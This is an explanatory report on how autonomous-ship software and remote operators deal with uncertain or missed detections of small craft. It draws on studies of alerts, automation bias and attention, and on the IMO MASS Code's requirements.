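A human lookout could in principle catch what the software misses, but the software's marks may make that harder. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) asked sixteen people, half of them military, to search pictures of hilly terrain, which filled 270° around them, for tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed toward half of the targets and turned into a frame once the target was in view. Some scenes also contained a nuclear device, and participants knew that reporting it took priority over everything else.

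The arrows helped participants find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from the device. Participants were more likely to find expected targets than unexpected ones, regardless of the targets' priority. So telling remote operators that a person in the water matters more than any ship probably won't be enough to make them notice that person.

People noticed the unexpected device somewhat more often when the arrow and frame were tied to positions in the scene than when they stayed at a fixed place on the display. This modestly supports drawing boxes on the camera image rather than listing targets at the side of the screen.

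*Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), a doctoral thesis, reports a series of experiments, the last in virtual reality, in which useful cues narrowed attention and impaired the search for targets without cues. Cues irrelevant to the task added clutter and, in some settings, may also have made people more likely to overlook things. On a ship's camera image, correct boxes around a dozen moored yachts could have the same effects on an operator looking for a swimmer, because the yachts are irrelevant to that search.

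There is also evidence that both the benefit and the harm shrink when cues are less reliable. If so, improving a detector could make its operator less likely to notice the boats it misses. In an invented example, a detector finds 90% of boats and the operator notices 40% of the rest, for a total of 94%. An improved detector finds 92%, but the operator now relies on it and notices only 10% of the rest, so the total falls to 92.8%. Testing the detector alone would not reveal this drop.

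### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

Medical screening offers the closest parallel, because a cancer the software misses goes unmarked, as a missed kayak does on a ship's display. In breast screening, computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspected problems on X-ray images, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) chose 60 cases, 30 of which contained cancer. The software had correctly marked only ten of the cancers. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks, and nineteen others saw them without the marks.

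| How the computer had marked the cancer | Recalled by readers with marks | Recalled by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Only in the wrong place (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Not at all (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. With those six excluded, the figures for unmarked cancers were 33% with the computer and 54% without it, and the difference was still highly significant.

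The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results. The readers who saw no marks did better even on the cancers the computer had marked correctly, although that difference was not significant, so they may have been better readers or more willing to recall patients. This could explain part of the gap, but the gap was widest where the computer had left no mark.

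Alberdi and colleagues suggest that missing marks could mislead readers in two ways. Readers may search an unmarked image less thoroughly, or they may notice something suspicious and decide that it's harmless because the computer didn't mark it. Signal detection measures are consistent with a mixture of the two. For unmarked cases, the published percentages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.75 with the computer and 1.07 without it, and a bias towards "no recall" of 1.18 with the computer and 0.64 without it. Readers' willingness to recall therefore changed more than their sensitivity. At sea, an operator might similarly see a dark patch on the camera image and take it for a wave because it has no box.

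The result is more worrying because the readers had earlier been trained to look at the films in the normal way before checking the computer's marks, so a rule of "look first" may not protect people. They also knew the software from a larger trial in which it had missed at most about a third of the cancers, and nobody told them that it missed two thirds in the new set. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the share of missed cancers was the same as before. A remote operator could be just as slow to notice that rain has halved a detector's ability to find small boats.

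In the larger trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without the marks, and the marks made no significant difference to their average performance. But the trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed. A trial of an electronic lookout could hide the same problem if nearly all the traffic is ships that the lookout detects easily.

### Rare objects and long watches

People tend to miss a rare target more often than a common one, even when it is equally visible. Part of the reason may be a sensible adjustment to the odds. Suppose that an observer's impression of a patch of sea is on average two standard deviations stronger when a boat is there (d′ = 2). To make as few mistakes as possible, the observer should report a boat whenever the impression is stronger than

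d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

where p is the share of patches that contain a boat and zero is the average impression of empty sea. If half of the patches contain a boat, the cut-off is 1 and the observer finds 84% of the boats. If only 1% do, the cut-off rises to 3.3 and the observer finds about 10%, with the same eyesight and the same boats.

That cut-off minimises the number of mistakes, but it is wrong for safety because it treats missing a boat as no worse than checking a wave. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best cut-off goes back to 1. Operators may not adjust that far, because they are often reminded of false alarms and hardly ever of misses.

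Alberdi and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Egglin and Feinstein in which radiologists' readings changed with how common the disease was in the set of images. They also cite a comparison in which readers' accuracy in tests, where cancers were common, was a poor predictor of their accuracy in the clinic. A simulator trial that shows the operator a kayak that the autonomy has missed every ten minutes would therefore probably give too favourable a result.

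Long periods without events make this worse. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe expects that operators supervising several highly automated ships will seldom need to intervene, and will lose skills and "ship sense" as a result. Researchers have begun to include waiting time in their experiments. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng had 32 gamers and navigators monitor one or three simulated vessels for 5 or 30 minutes before they had to intervene, though even 30 minutes is short compared with a working watch.

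### Coverage displays

A coverage display shows which kinds of object the sensors could have detected, and where. Of the four remedies considered here, only this one directly addresses how much an operator can infer from the absence of a detection. On a chart, it could shade the water where the system would probably miss a kayak, and the operator could switch the shading to yachts or buoys.

A single ring marked "camera range" would not be enough, because range depends on the camera and the size of the boat. Maritime Reporter (2021) gives ABB's detection ranges for a zoom camera in good visibility as 5.7 km for a 7 m boat and 11.4 km for a 10.2 m boat. By the estimate above, the fixed, wide-angle cameras on the Danish ferries would detect a 10 m boat only within about 500 m. Much of this difference comes from zoom, but a zoomed-in camera sees only a narrow strip of the horizon. The display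 would therefore also have to show when the camera last searched each direction, and restore the shading as that search gets older.

Good coverage information still doesn't tell the operator where to look first, because it leaves out how likely a boat was to be there. Suppose the system has reported nothing in three sectors:

| Sector | Chance of a small craft beforehand | Probability of detection | Chance after silence |
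|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, into low sun | 1% | 0.05 | 0.95% |
| Starboard, off a yacht harbour | 5% | 0.9 | 0.52% |
| Port, open sea | 0.2% | 0.3 | 0.14% |

A coverage display would correctly rank the glare first, but it would then rank the open sea above the harbour, although a missed boat is almost four times as likely off the harbour. The software could combine coverage with the starting chances in one map of remaining risk, but those chances would be guesses, and a precise-looking map would hide that. It is simpler to show coverage alone and rely on the operator's local knowledge, as on *Pernille*.

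The drawing is also only as accurate as the probabilities of detection used to make it. Few measurements exist for kayaks or swimmers in different sea states, and a designer who used the probability of detecting a ship instead would shade far too little water.

Experience with similar displays is mixed. Mariners rarely use the quality stars on electronic charts, which are a kind of coverage display because they partly indicate whether surveyors searched the whole seabed. But the heartbeat display that warned drivers of fog did get them to look at the road more. Hope's students treated the edge of an uncertain zone as a boundary, so operators might treat water just inside the "covered" area as clear. Gradual shading might reduce that risk. It would also be more accurate, because the chance of detecting a kayak doesn't drop to zero at any particular distance.

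### Showing weak detections

The software can also lower its threshold and show the objects it would normally discard, along with more false alarms. Across 111 images in the Danish test, the software reported 40 buoys and ships that weren't there, even at its normal setting. At that rate, a camera taking one image per second would produce a new false report about every three seconds.

Checking every weak detection is impractical. The 1,000 discarded boxes in the earlier example would take nearly three hours to check with the zoom camera, at ten seconds each.

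The screening software in the mammography study already worked somewhat like this. In earlier evaluations it had marked about 90% of cancers, but it made about two marks per case, most of them false. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that with so many distracting marks, readers may learn more from the absence of marks than from their presence. Lowering the threshold could affect a ship's operator in the same way. If it raised the probability of detecting a kayak from 0.3 to 0.5, the absence of a mark would lower a 1% chance that a kayak is present to 0.5% instead of 0.7%. The operator might think an area without even a weak mark is far safer than that.

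Weak detections are probably more useful shown as a history than as separate alarms. If the display kept each one as a faint dot for a minute or two, like a fading radar trail, the operator could look for dots that form a line, which is roughly what track-before-detect software does. The dots could stay hidden until the operator asks for them, for example before a turn towards a beach. Nobody seems to have tested this with ship operators, and the display would still not show a kayak if the detector never proposed a box for it.

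### Flagging disagreement between sensors

A radar echo without a matching camera detection may be a wave, or a boat that the camera has missed. A display could flag such cases for the operator to check. How many boats this would catch depends on how visible they are. If the sensors' misses are independent, the results for two kinds of boat might be:

| | Small yacht (radar 0.7, camera 0.5) | Kayak (radar 0.1, camera 0.3) |
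|---|---|---|
| Both sensors detect it | 35% | 3% |
| Only one detects it | 50% | 34% |
| Neither detects it | 15% | 63% |

The flag would be useful for yachts, but most kayaks would produce no disagreement. The real figures are probably worse, because a rough sea creates radar clutter and whitecaps at the same time, so both sensors tend to miss the same boats.

Software could reduce the number of flags by searching the camera image before flagging a radar echo. Blanke and colleagues propose giving the positions of radar detections to the camera's neural network so that it can examine those places more closely. The display would then need to flag an echo only if the closer search left it unexplained and conditions were good enough for the camera to have seen a boat.

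Records of disagreement could also help to estimate how much the system misses. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Suppose that during a season the radar found 70 small craft and the camera found 50, including 35 that the radar also found. If the two sensors' misses are independent, the estimated total is 70 × 50 / 35 = 100. Together the sensors found 85, so they missed about 15. But the counts and the estimate would be the same if there were also 50 kayaks that neither sensor could detect. The method therefore gives a minimum, and it is least reliable for objects that both sensors tend to miss, which are the ones that matter most here.

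### The raw picture

Showing the operator the unprocessed camera image or radar picture is the only remedy that can reveal an object all the software has missed. It works only if the object is visible on the screen and the operator is looking.

*Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios* (Bram, Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes a test close to this question on the Stockholm ferry *Estelle*. In one drill, a mariner played the remote operator from the ferry's bridge, with the windows covered and only the ferry's screens to work from. The screens showed four camera feeds and a chart with lidar data. A floating life vest stood in for a person in the water. The lidar did not detect the vest, although participants said it can pick up birds and canoeists, and the ferry had no software for finding people in the water.

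The remote operator struggled to find the vest on the cameras, although it was daylight, the weather was fairly calm and the operator knew the vest was there. The mariner on deck eventually called out its direction and distance. This was a single drill, and the participants thought a real person would have been easier to see. However, a remote operator on a normal watch would have no reason to suspect that anyone was in the water. Bram and colleagues point out that the operator in the drill could also feel the ferry move, which wouldn't be possible ashore.

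Screen size is part of the problem. The Danish ferries' two colour cameras have a combined view 110° wide. If that view fills a tile 960 pixels wide, each degree gets about nine pixels. A ten-metre boat two nautical miles away is then about one pixel long, and a five-metre kayak at 500 m is about five. An operator watching several ships on such tiles would not be able to see the small craft in the raw pictures. Zooming in helps, but the operator first needs a reason to choose a direction, which a coverage display or a flag could provide.

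Even on a crewed bridge, screens compete with the view through the window for the operator's attention. Khalique (2024) used eye tracking in simulators and on real ships to measure how multi-function displays affect the visual lookout, and recommends ways to reduce the distraction. Any new layer of shading or flags would add to that distraction, so it would have to prompt the operator to look back at the sea often enough to make up for the time spent reading it.

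### Has anyone tested this with ship operators?

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a particular cue helps operators notice a small craft that the ship's software has missed. Such a test would compare how often operators supervising the ship notice the craft with and without the cue. In *Estelle*'s drill, the lidar missed the object, as this test would require, but the operator knew about the object and there was no cue to compare.

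*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) also comes close to testing this, but in its experiment the system detected the hazard itself. Its system uses vision-language models, which can describe an image in words, to recognise hazards around an autonomous vessel. Five people played captains supervising several ferries from ashore. When the system detected an anomaly, they moved to a remote-control station to monitor the ferry and, if necessary, steer it to the nearest dock. The anomaly was a diver's flag on a blue buoy. Nobody had told the participants about it, so they had to recognise it from the scene or from the system's explanation.

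The scenario is well chosen, because a conventional detector might correctly report a buoy and still miss the danger, a diver below the surface whom the ship's cameras and radars can't detect. But the system raised the alarm, so the study didn't test what people do when it gives no alarm. Only two of the five participants had any boating experience, and the researchers intended the study to improve the prototype, not to produce statistically strong results.

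Recent accidents also offer little evidence about missed kayaks. MarineLink reports that MAIB, in its annual report of July 2025, saw no sign of a fall in significant collisions between merchant vessels and listed three, including the one in which the *Solong* struck the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate*. These ships were large enough for radar to detect easily. MAIB also found that people can be reluctant to use system functions that would alert them to impending problems. If remote operators behave the same way, a coverage display or a layer of weak detections that they have to switch on may stay off when they need it.

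## When should uncertainty raise an alert or change the ship's behaviour instead?

A cue on the screen helps only if the operator looks at it and draws the right conclusion. The ship's software can also raise an alert about a doubtful detection, or act on it by pointing a camera at the spot, slowing down or passing at a greater distance. Pointing a camera has almost no drawbacks, so even a weak detection justifies it. An alert takes up the operator's time, and a change of course or speed can create a new danger, so both need better evidence. Slowing down can also protect a boat that no sensor has detected yet, because the software can set the speed by how far its sensors can see.

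### What each response costs

Let p be the probability that the object is real, B the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and c the cost of the response whether or not the object is real. The response is worthwhile when pB is greater than c, or

p > c / B

With invented costs, and a harm of 1,000 units for hitting a boat, the thresholds might be:

| Response | Cost | Worthwhile when p is above |
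|---|---|---|
| Point the zoom camera | 1 | 0.1% |
| Alert the operator | 20 | 2% |
| Slow down or pass wider | 100 | 10% |

The table assumes that each response would prevent the collision, which overstates the benefit of the first two. A camera helps only if the image resolves the uncertainty, and an alert helps only if the operator responds. If operators respond to half of the alerts, B halves and the threshold for an alert rises to 4%.

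Showing the detection and leaving the judgement to the operator is the least disruptive option, and it makes use of local knowledge. It suits a doubtful object several miles away. A ship at 19 knots takes more than nine minutes to reach a boat three miles ahead, but only about 30 seconds if the boat is 300 m ahead. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which operators could be expected to need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simplified scenarios, so an alert alone would come too late at 300 m.

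### Why most alerts can be false

A detector that catches 95% of real boats and wrongly flags only 2% of everything else can still produce mostly false alerts when boats are rare. If 1 candidate in 200 is a real boat, 20,000 candidates include 100 boats. The detector flags 95 of the boats, but also 398 of the 19,900 waves and reflections, so only 95 of its 493 alerts, or about 19%, are right.

The share of correct alerts is low because few candidates are real boats. If 1 candidate in 20 were real, 71% of the alerts would be correct, but if 1 in 2,000 were real, only about 2% would be. The same ship's alerts could therefore be mostly correct off a yacht harbour and almost always wrong in the open sea.

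In terms of signal detection theory, this detector has a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.7. Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged and only exchanges misses for false alarms:

| Share of non-boats flagged | Boats caught (of 100) | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98 | 995 | 9% |
| 2% | 95 | 398 | 19% |
| 0.5% | 87 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 73 | 20 | 79% |

As with a human lookout, the best threshold depends on how common boats are and how bad each mistake is. If π is the share of candidates that are real, the detector should raise an alert when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a boat as from something else, where

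β = (1 − π)/π × (cost of a false alert / cost of a miss)

If a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alert, β is 1 in this example. The detector then catches about 97% of the boats and flags 3.2% of everything else, and only 13% of its alerts are correct. So most alerts can be false even if the designer chose well. But the calculation assumes that operators take the thousandth alert as seriously as the first.

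### Do operators stop responding?

That assumption is doubtful when one person supervises several ships. According to Porathe, one operator in the MUNIN research project was expected to monitor six vessels on the open ocean. If the detector in the example examined 2,000 candidates a day on each ship, the operator would get almost 300 alerts a day, or one every five minutes.

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students respond to alarms while working on another task. For about nine in ten students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true. An operator who did this with the 493 alerts, 95 of which were boats, would respond to 19% of them and find only about 18 of the boats, unless something helped to tell real alerts from false ones.

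False alarms can also do more harm than misses. In *On the independence of compliance and reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students perform a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automated aid. Performance suffered more when the aid was prone to false alarms than when it was prone to misses. False alarms made the students less willing to act on alerts and to rely on the aid when it was silent, whereas misses seemed to reduce only their reliance on its silence. Some distrust of a silent lookout system might be useful, but checking for missed detections takes time away from watching other ships.

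Professionals don't always react this way. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 alerts from actual operations about aircraft on converging paths, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them later. They had often dealt with the conflict before the alert came.

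I think remote operators would treat alerts about large ships much as the controllers treated theirs, because they can see those ships on the radar and follow them. The comparison is weak for kayaks, because an operator who can't make out the kayak on the screen has nothing to check the alert against, and the share of false alerts could be far higher than 45%.

### Letting the user set the threshold

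Some products let users choose how confident the system must be before it reports a target. Yachting's *Lookout AI-Based Collision Avoidance* describes a camera system for crewed yachts, mostly of 30 to 65 feet, whose owners can adjust its sensitivity from 1 to 5. A higher setting requires less confidence that a target exists, so the system is likely to catch targets sooner, but with more false alarms. The magazine compares the scale to radar gain.

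This is reasonable for a skipper who knows the waters and can look through the windscreen. But false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so skippers will tend to lower the setting with experience. The scale also doesn't show what a setting means in practice. An owner choosing between 2 and 3 would need to know how many more lobster-pot buoys the system would miss, and that number would vary with the sea state.

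In a remote operations centre, one watch could also inherit a low detector setting from the previous watch. IMO already requires radars to show their gain and clutter settings permanently, and an adjustable detector needs to show its setting permanently too.

Yachting also describes three levels of marking: a white triangle for every detected target, a yellow triangle for a target in the yacht's path, and a pulsing icon for a collision hazard. These levels show how dangerous a target would be but don't indicate how likely it is to exist.

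### Alarms that state a likelihood

A graded alarm replaces the single threshold with two or more. In the example, the designer could label a candidate "probable" if it passes the strictest threshold in the table and "possible" if it passes only the 2% one:

| Grade | Real boats | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 73 | 20 | 79% |
| Possible | 22 | 378 | 5.5% |

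An operator who answers only the "probable" alerts deals with 93 alerts instead of 493 and still finds 73 boats.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested this idea in *Likelihood alarm displays*. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether a set of numbers contained a signal, and a simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was through colours or synthetic speech. The study found that such alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and don't necessarily add to the load. In *Supporting attention allocation in multitask environments* (2014), Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded alarms with ordinary ones, again with a second task. Participants trusted the graded alarms more, responded to more of them and did better on both tasks. They did best when they could also check the raw data.

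The second task may explain why graded alarms helped these participants, while confidence labels didn't help the students who chose between uncrewed vehicles.

The lower grade is the weak point, because an operator will soon learn that "possible" nearly always means a wave and will then miss most of the 22 boats in that group. Small craft would be over-represented among those boats, because the evidence for them tends to be weaker.

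Likelihood is also different from urgency. Bridge alert management, IMO's scheme for ships' alerts, sorts them into emergency alarms, alarms, warnings and cautions according to how soon the crew must act. A doubtful detection should not automatically be a caution, the lowest of the four, because a 40% chance of a swimmer 300 m ahead is more urgent than a ship detected with certainty five miles away.

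### Checking with another sensor first

Software can check many weak detections before alerting the operator. Suppose the ship points a zoom camera at each of the 493 candidates, and the closer look confirms 90% of the real boats but also 5% of the false ones. The operator then gets about 105 alerts, of which 81% are right. Checking all 493 at ten seconds each takes 82 minutes, which is easily manageable if the 20,000 candidates are spread over several days.

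The second look would reject about ten of the 95 boats, which is a reason to keep rejected candidates on the display as faint dots. A zoom camera facing the same glare as the wide-angle camera adds very little as a second sensor, but a thermal camera or a fresh radar sweep might add a lot.

With a single zoom camera, too many weak detections on one side could leave the other side unsearched for minutes.

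### Steering around a boat that may not exist

Collision-avoidance software can use uncertainty without any alert or symbol. *Foundation models on the bridge* outlines one common method, scenario-based model predictive control. The software simulates a limited set of courses and speeds, and scores each one for collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations and the effort of the manoeuvre. Uncertainty enters through the risk. In a simplified form, the score for each option is

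expected cost = p × P(close pass) × H + M

where p is the existence probability, P(close pass) is the chance of passing too close if the vessel is there, H is the harm of doing so and M is the cost of the manoeuvre.

In the earlier example, an approaching vessel with a displayed CPA of 0.2 miles had a 17% chance of passing within 0.1 miles. If H is 1,000, the expected loss from holding course is 170p, where p is the track's existence probability. Suppose a turn that widens the passing distance to 0.5 miles removes nearly all of the risk and has a loss of 20. The ship should then turn if p is above 0.12. If better tracking halves the error in the vessel's course, the chance of a close pass falls to 3%, the expected loss from holding course falls to 30p, and the threshold for turning rises to 0.67. If p is 0.6, the software would turn the ship in the first case and hold course in the second.

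A simpler method keeps a fixed distance from every track and adds a margin that grows with the position error. The method is easy to explain to an operator, who can see the margin on the chart. In crowded water, however, wide margins around many tracks with uncertain positions can overlap until no route is left and the ship has to stop.

Either method can make the ship's movements look strange to other ships. A ship that followed every change in an existence probability might turn away and back repeatedly. The collision regulations advise against a succession of small alterations because other ships may not notice or understand them. As Porathe notes, they call for early and substantial action. The software should therefore commit to a manoeuvre once it has begun, even if the detected boat turns out to be a wave. It also has to check that avoiding a possible boat doesn't take the ship too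 close to one that is definitely there.

### Slowing down for boats nobody has detected

None of these calculations includes a kayak the system isn't tracking, but the ship can still allow for one when choosing its speed. Rule 6 of the collision regulations, on safe speed, already requires ships with working radar to consider that the radar may not detect small vessels, ice and other floating objects at an adequate range.

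Software could apply this rule with numbers. If R is the range at which the sensors reliably detect a given kind of boat in the present conditions, and t is the time the ship needs to react and get clear, its speed should be no more than

v = R / t

If a ship needs 60 seconds to react and get clear, a detection range of 500 m allows a speed of about 16 knots. A range of 150 m, my rough estimate for the Danish ferries' fixed cameras detecting a kayak, allows less than 5 knots. A real calculation would also have to include how the particular ship turns and stops, and the time needed would change with speed.

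Few owners would accept a 5-knot limit for a whole voyage, and some large ships steer badly at that speed. The limit makes more sense in waters where kayaks are likely, such as near a beach in summer. It needs the same measurements as a coverage display, but it doesn't require the operator to notice anything, and if the estimate of R is too cautious, the ship arrives late.

### When automatic action makes things worse

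The cruise ship *Viking Sky*'s loss of power in a storm off Norway in March 2019 illustrates the danger of automation that acts on a risk without consulting the crew. In Porathe's probable account, written before the final accident report, the diesel generators produced 18 alarms for low lubricating oil between five and nine on the morning of the accident. Each cleared within seconds, and the ship continued. That afternoon, off a rocky shore, the automation shut the generators down because of low oil pressure. The ship, with 1,373 people on board, came within a ship's length of grounding.

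The automation shut down the engines to protect them from damage, without accounting for the rocks. According to Porathe, the engines were not about to fail within seconds. An autonomous navigation system could make a similar mistake by stopping for a possible swimmer in a narrow channel when a tanker is close behind.

Porathe argues that the crew should have had the chance to defer the shutdown. His countdown display for remote operators would let them choose another action with a click. If nobody responds, the ship carries out its own plan, because he thinks it should never hand over control to an unprepared operator. He also proposes operator readiness levels, which estimate how long a response may take. An operator who is following one ship into port may need seconds, while one who has been busy with another ship may need minutes. The ship's software could use these levels to check whether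 there is enough time for the operator to respond.

### A cautious manoeuvre while the operator gets ready

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) combines the alert and the automatic action. Its system, Semantic Lookout, is the one that recognised the diver's flag, and it also handles hazards such as a boat on fire. It works in these steps:

1. A fast monitor compares the camera view with the vessel's earlier experience and raises an alert if the scene looks unusual.
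2. Other software marks the water in the image and draws a few short, numbered paths that stay on it.
3. A vision-language model chooses one cautious path, or tells the vessel to hold its position.
4. The vessel follows that choice until the alert clears or the operator takes over with a joystick, which has priority at all times.

The model can choose only from these paths and can't change the voyage plan. This limits the damage from a bad answer, although a path that is clear of obstacles may still be the wrong one.

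The researchers tested the system on 40 harbour scenes. Models that answered in under ten seconds did nearly as well at scene understanding as slower ones. The system's choices matched human judgement better than simple geometric rules and kept the vessel farther from fires. The whole sequence, from alert to joystick, worked in a live harbour run.

The main argument for this design is the time operators need to respond. Besides the 20 seconds for inland vessels, the paper cites survey results suggesting that crews of conventional merchant ships may need minutes to respond and understand a situation. It also cites a controlled study by Veitch and colleagues in which operators did worse with three vessels than with one, and having 20 seconds instead of 60 affected the outcome. A ship making 19 knots covers almost 600 m in a minute, so its behaviour while the operator is responding matters.

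The system uses only a camera, and the evidence for its fast monitor comes from a small test. The system is also aimed more at unfamiliar scenes than at objects the camera can't make out. A kayak that fills three pixels doesn't make a harbour look unusual, so the monitor probably wouldn't raise an alert.

### What the MASS Code requires

IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* as resolution MSC.595(111) in May 2026, and it has been available for voluntary use since 1 July. It covers cargo ships, not passenger ferries such as *Estelle*. IMO invites governments to apply it to ships under 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable.

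The Code has no paragraph that asks for uncertainty or confidence to appear on the operator's display. Several come close:

| Subject | What the Code asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness (Part III, 16.4.2) | Continuous monitoring and analysis, with "all analysis accessible as necessary" | Whether the software has to calculate an existence probability at all |
| Sensor degradation (Part II, 8.3.2.2) | A system "able to detect whether its current state of operation meets the ODD" | Which objects it must detect within those limits |
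| Alerts (Part II, 13.4.1) | An alert when a critical system "exceeds or is about to exceed" those limits | When a doubtful object deserves an alert |
| Operator's interface (Part II, 10.7) | "accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information" | Whether information is sufficient without its margin of error |

The operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions in which a system can work as intended. If a camera's documents specify a minimum visibility, the ship must detect when haze has reduced visibility below it. This requirement is the Code's nearest equivalent to the heartbeat display that warned drivers of fog. It covers conditions rather than particular objects, so a camera that misses a kayak in clear weather is still within its limits and triggers no response.

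A ship that loses the use of its cameras in fog may also carry on. IMO calls this a degraded state, and the ship has to enter a predefined fallback state only when it can no longer stay within the limits set for the ship as a whole. Those limits therefore determine whether fog leads to an alert, a lower speed or a stop.

I don't think the word "unambiguous" should discourage designers from showing doubt, though it could. A dashed symbol labelled "60% chance that this is a real object" is unambiguous, whereas a solid symbol for the same object is misleading. The Code also requires software to let people verify "the accuracy of system output", and an operator can hardly do that for a detection without knowing how reliable it is. A government could cite this wording to require uncertainty cues, but a manufacturer could equally argue that a camera image and a sensor-status light are enough.

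IMO asks designers to minimise the number of alerts and, where practicable, to raise no more than one for each situation. This favours checking with another sensor before alerting. However, IMO also classes abnormal conditions that affect more than one ship as alarms. A fog bank over two supervised ships might be such a condition, which could favour alerting without that check.

Under the Code, the master must approve any change to the voyage plan, but the ship may act by itself to avoid a collision and may deviate from its route within predefined limits. A designer who wants the ship to slow down when its sensors perform poorly would do well to have the master approve those limits before departure. The operator must be able to override the navigation system by means that are "simple to operate" and work immediately. The draft that *Foundation models on the bridge* quotes required this "at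 all times". The adopted text omits those words and requires it from any location where someone can control navigation.

### Class societies and the next version

The details will depend largely on each ship's approval. Under the Code, the flag state can let a recognised organisation issue the certificates. This is usually a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them. The builder and the flag state agree on the criteria, and remote operators must help validate the system in realistic scenarios. Those scenarios would be a good place to include a kayak that the autonomy misses, although the Code doesn't require this.

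For more detailed rules, IMO refers to the International Association of Classification Societies' requirements on computer-based systems (UR E22) and cyber resilience (UR E26 and E27). These cover the quality and protection of software and equipment in general, but don't set a detection rate for small craft or a way of displaying uncertainty. Individual societies add their own guidelines, including one from DNV on autonomous and remotely operated vessels.

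IMO's Maritime Safety Committee could begin to fill the gap at its next session, from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). The one relevant task listed for the session in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) is to re-establish a working group to plan how governments will gather experience with the voluntary Code. IMO expects to develop a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.
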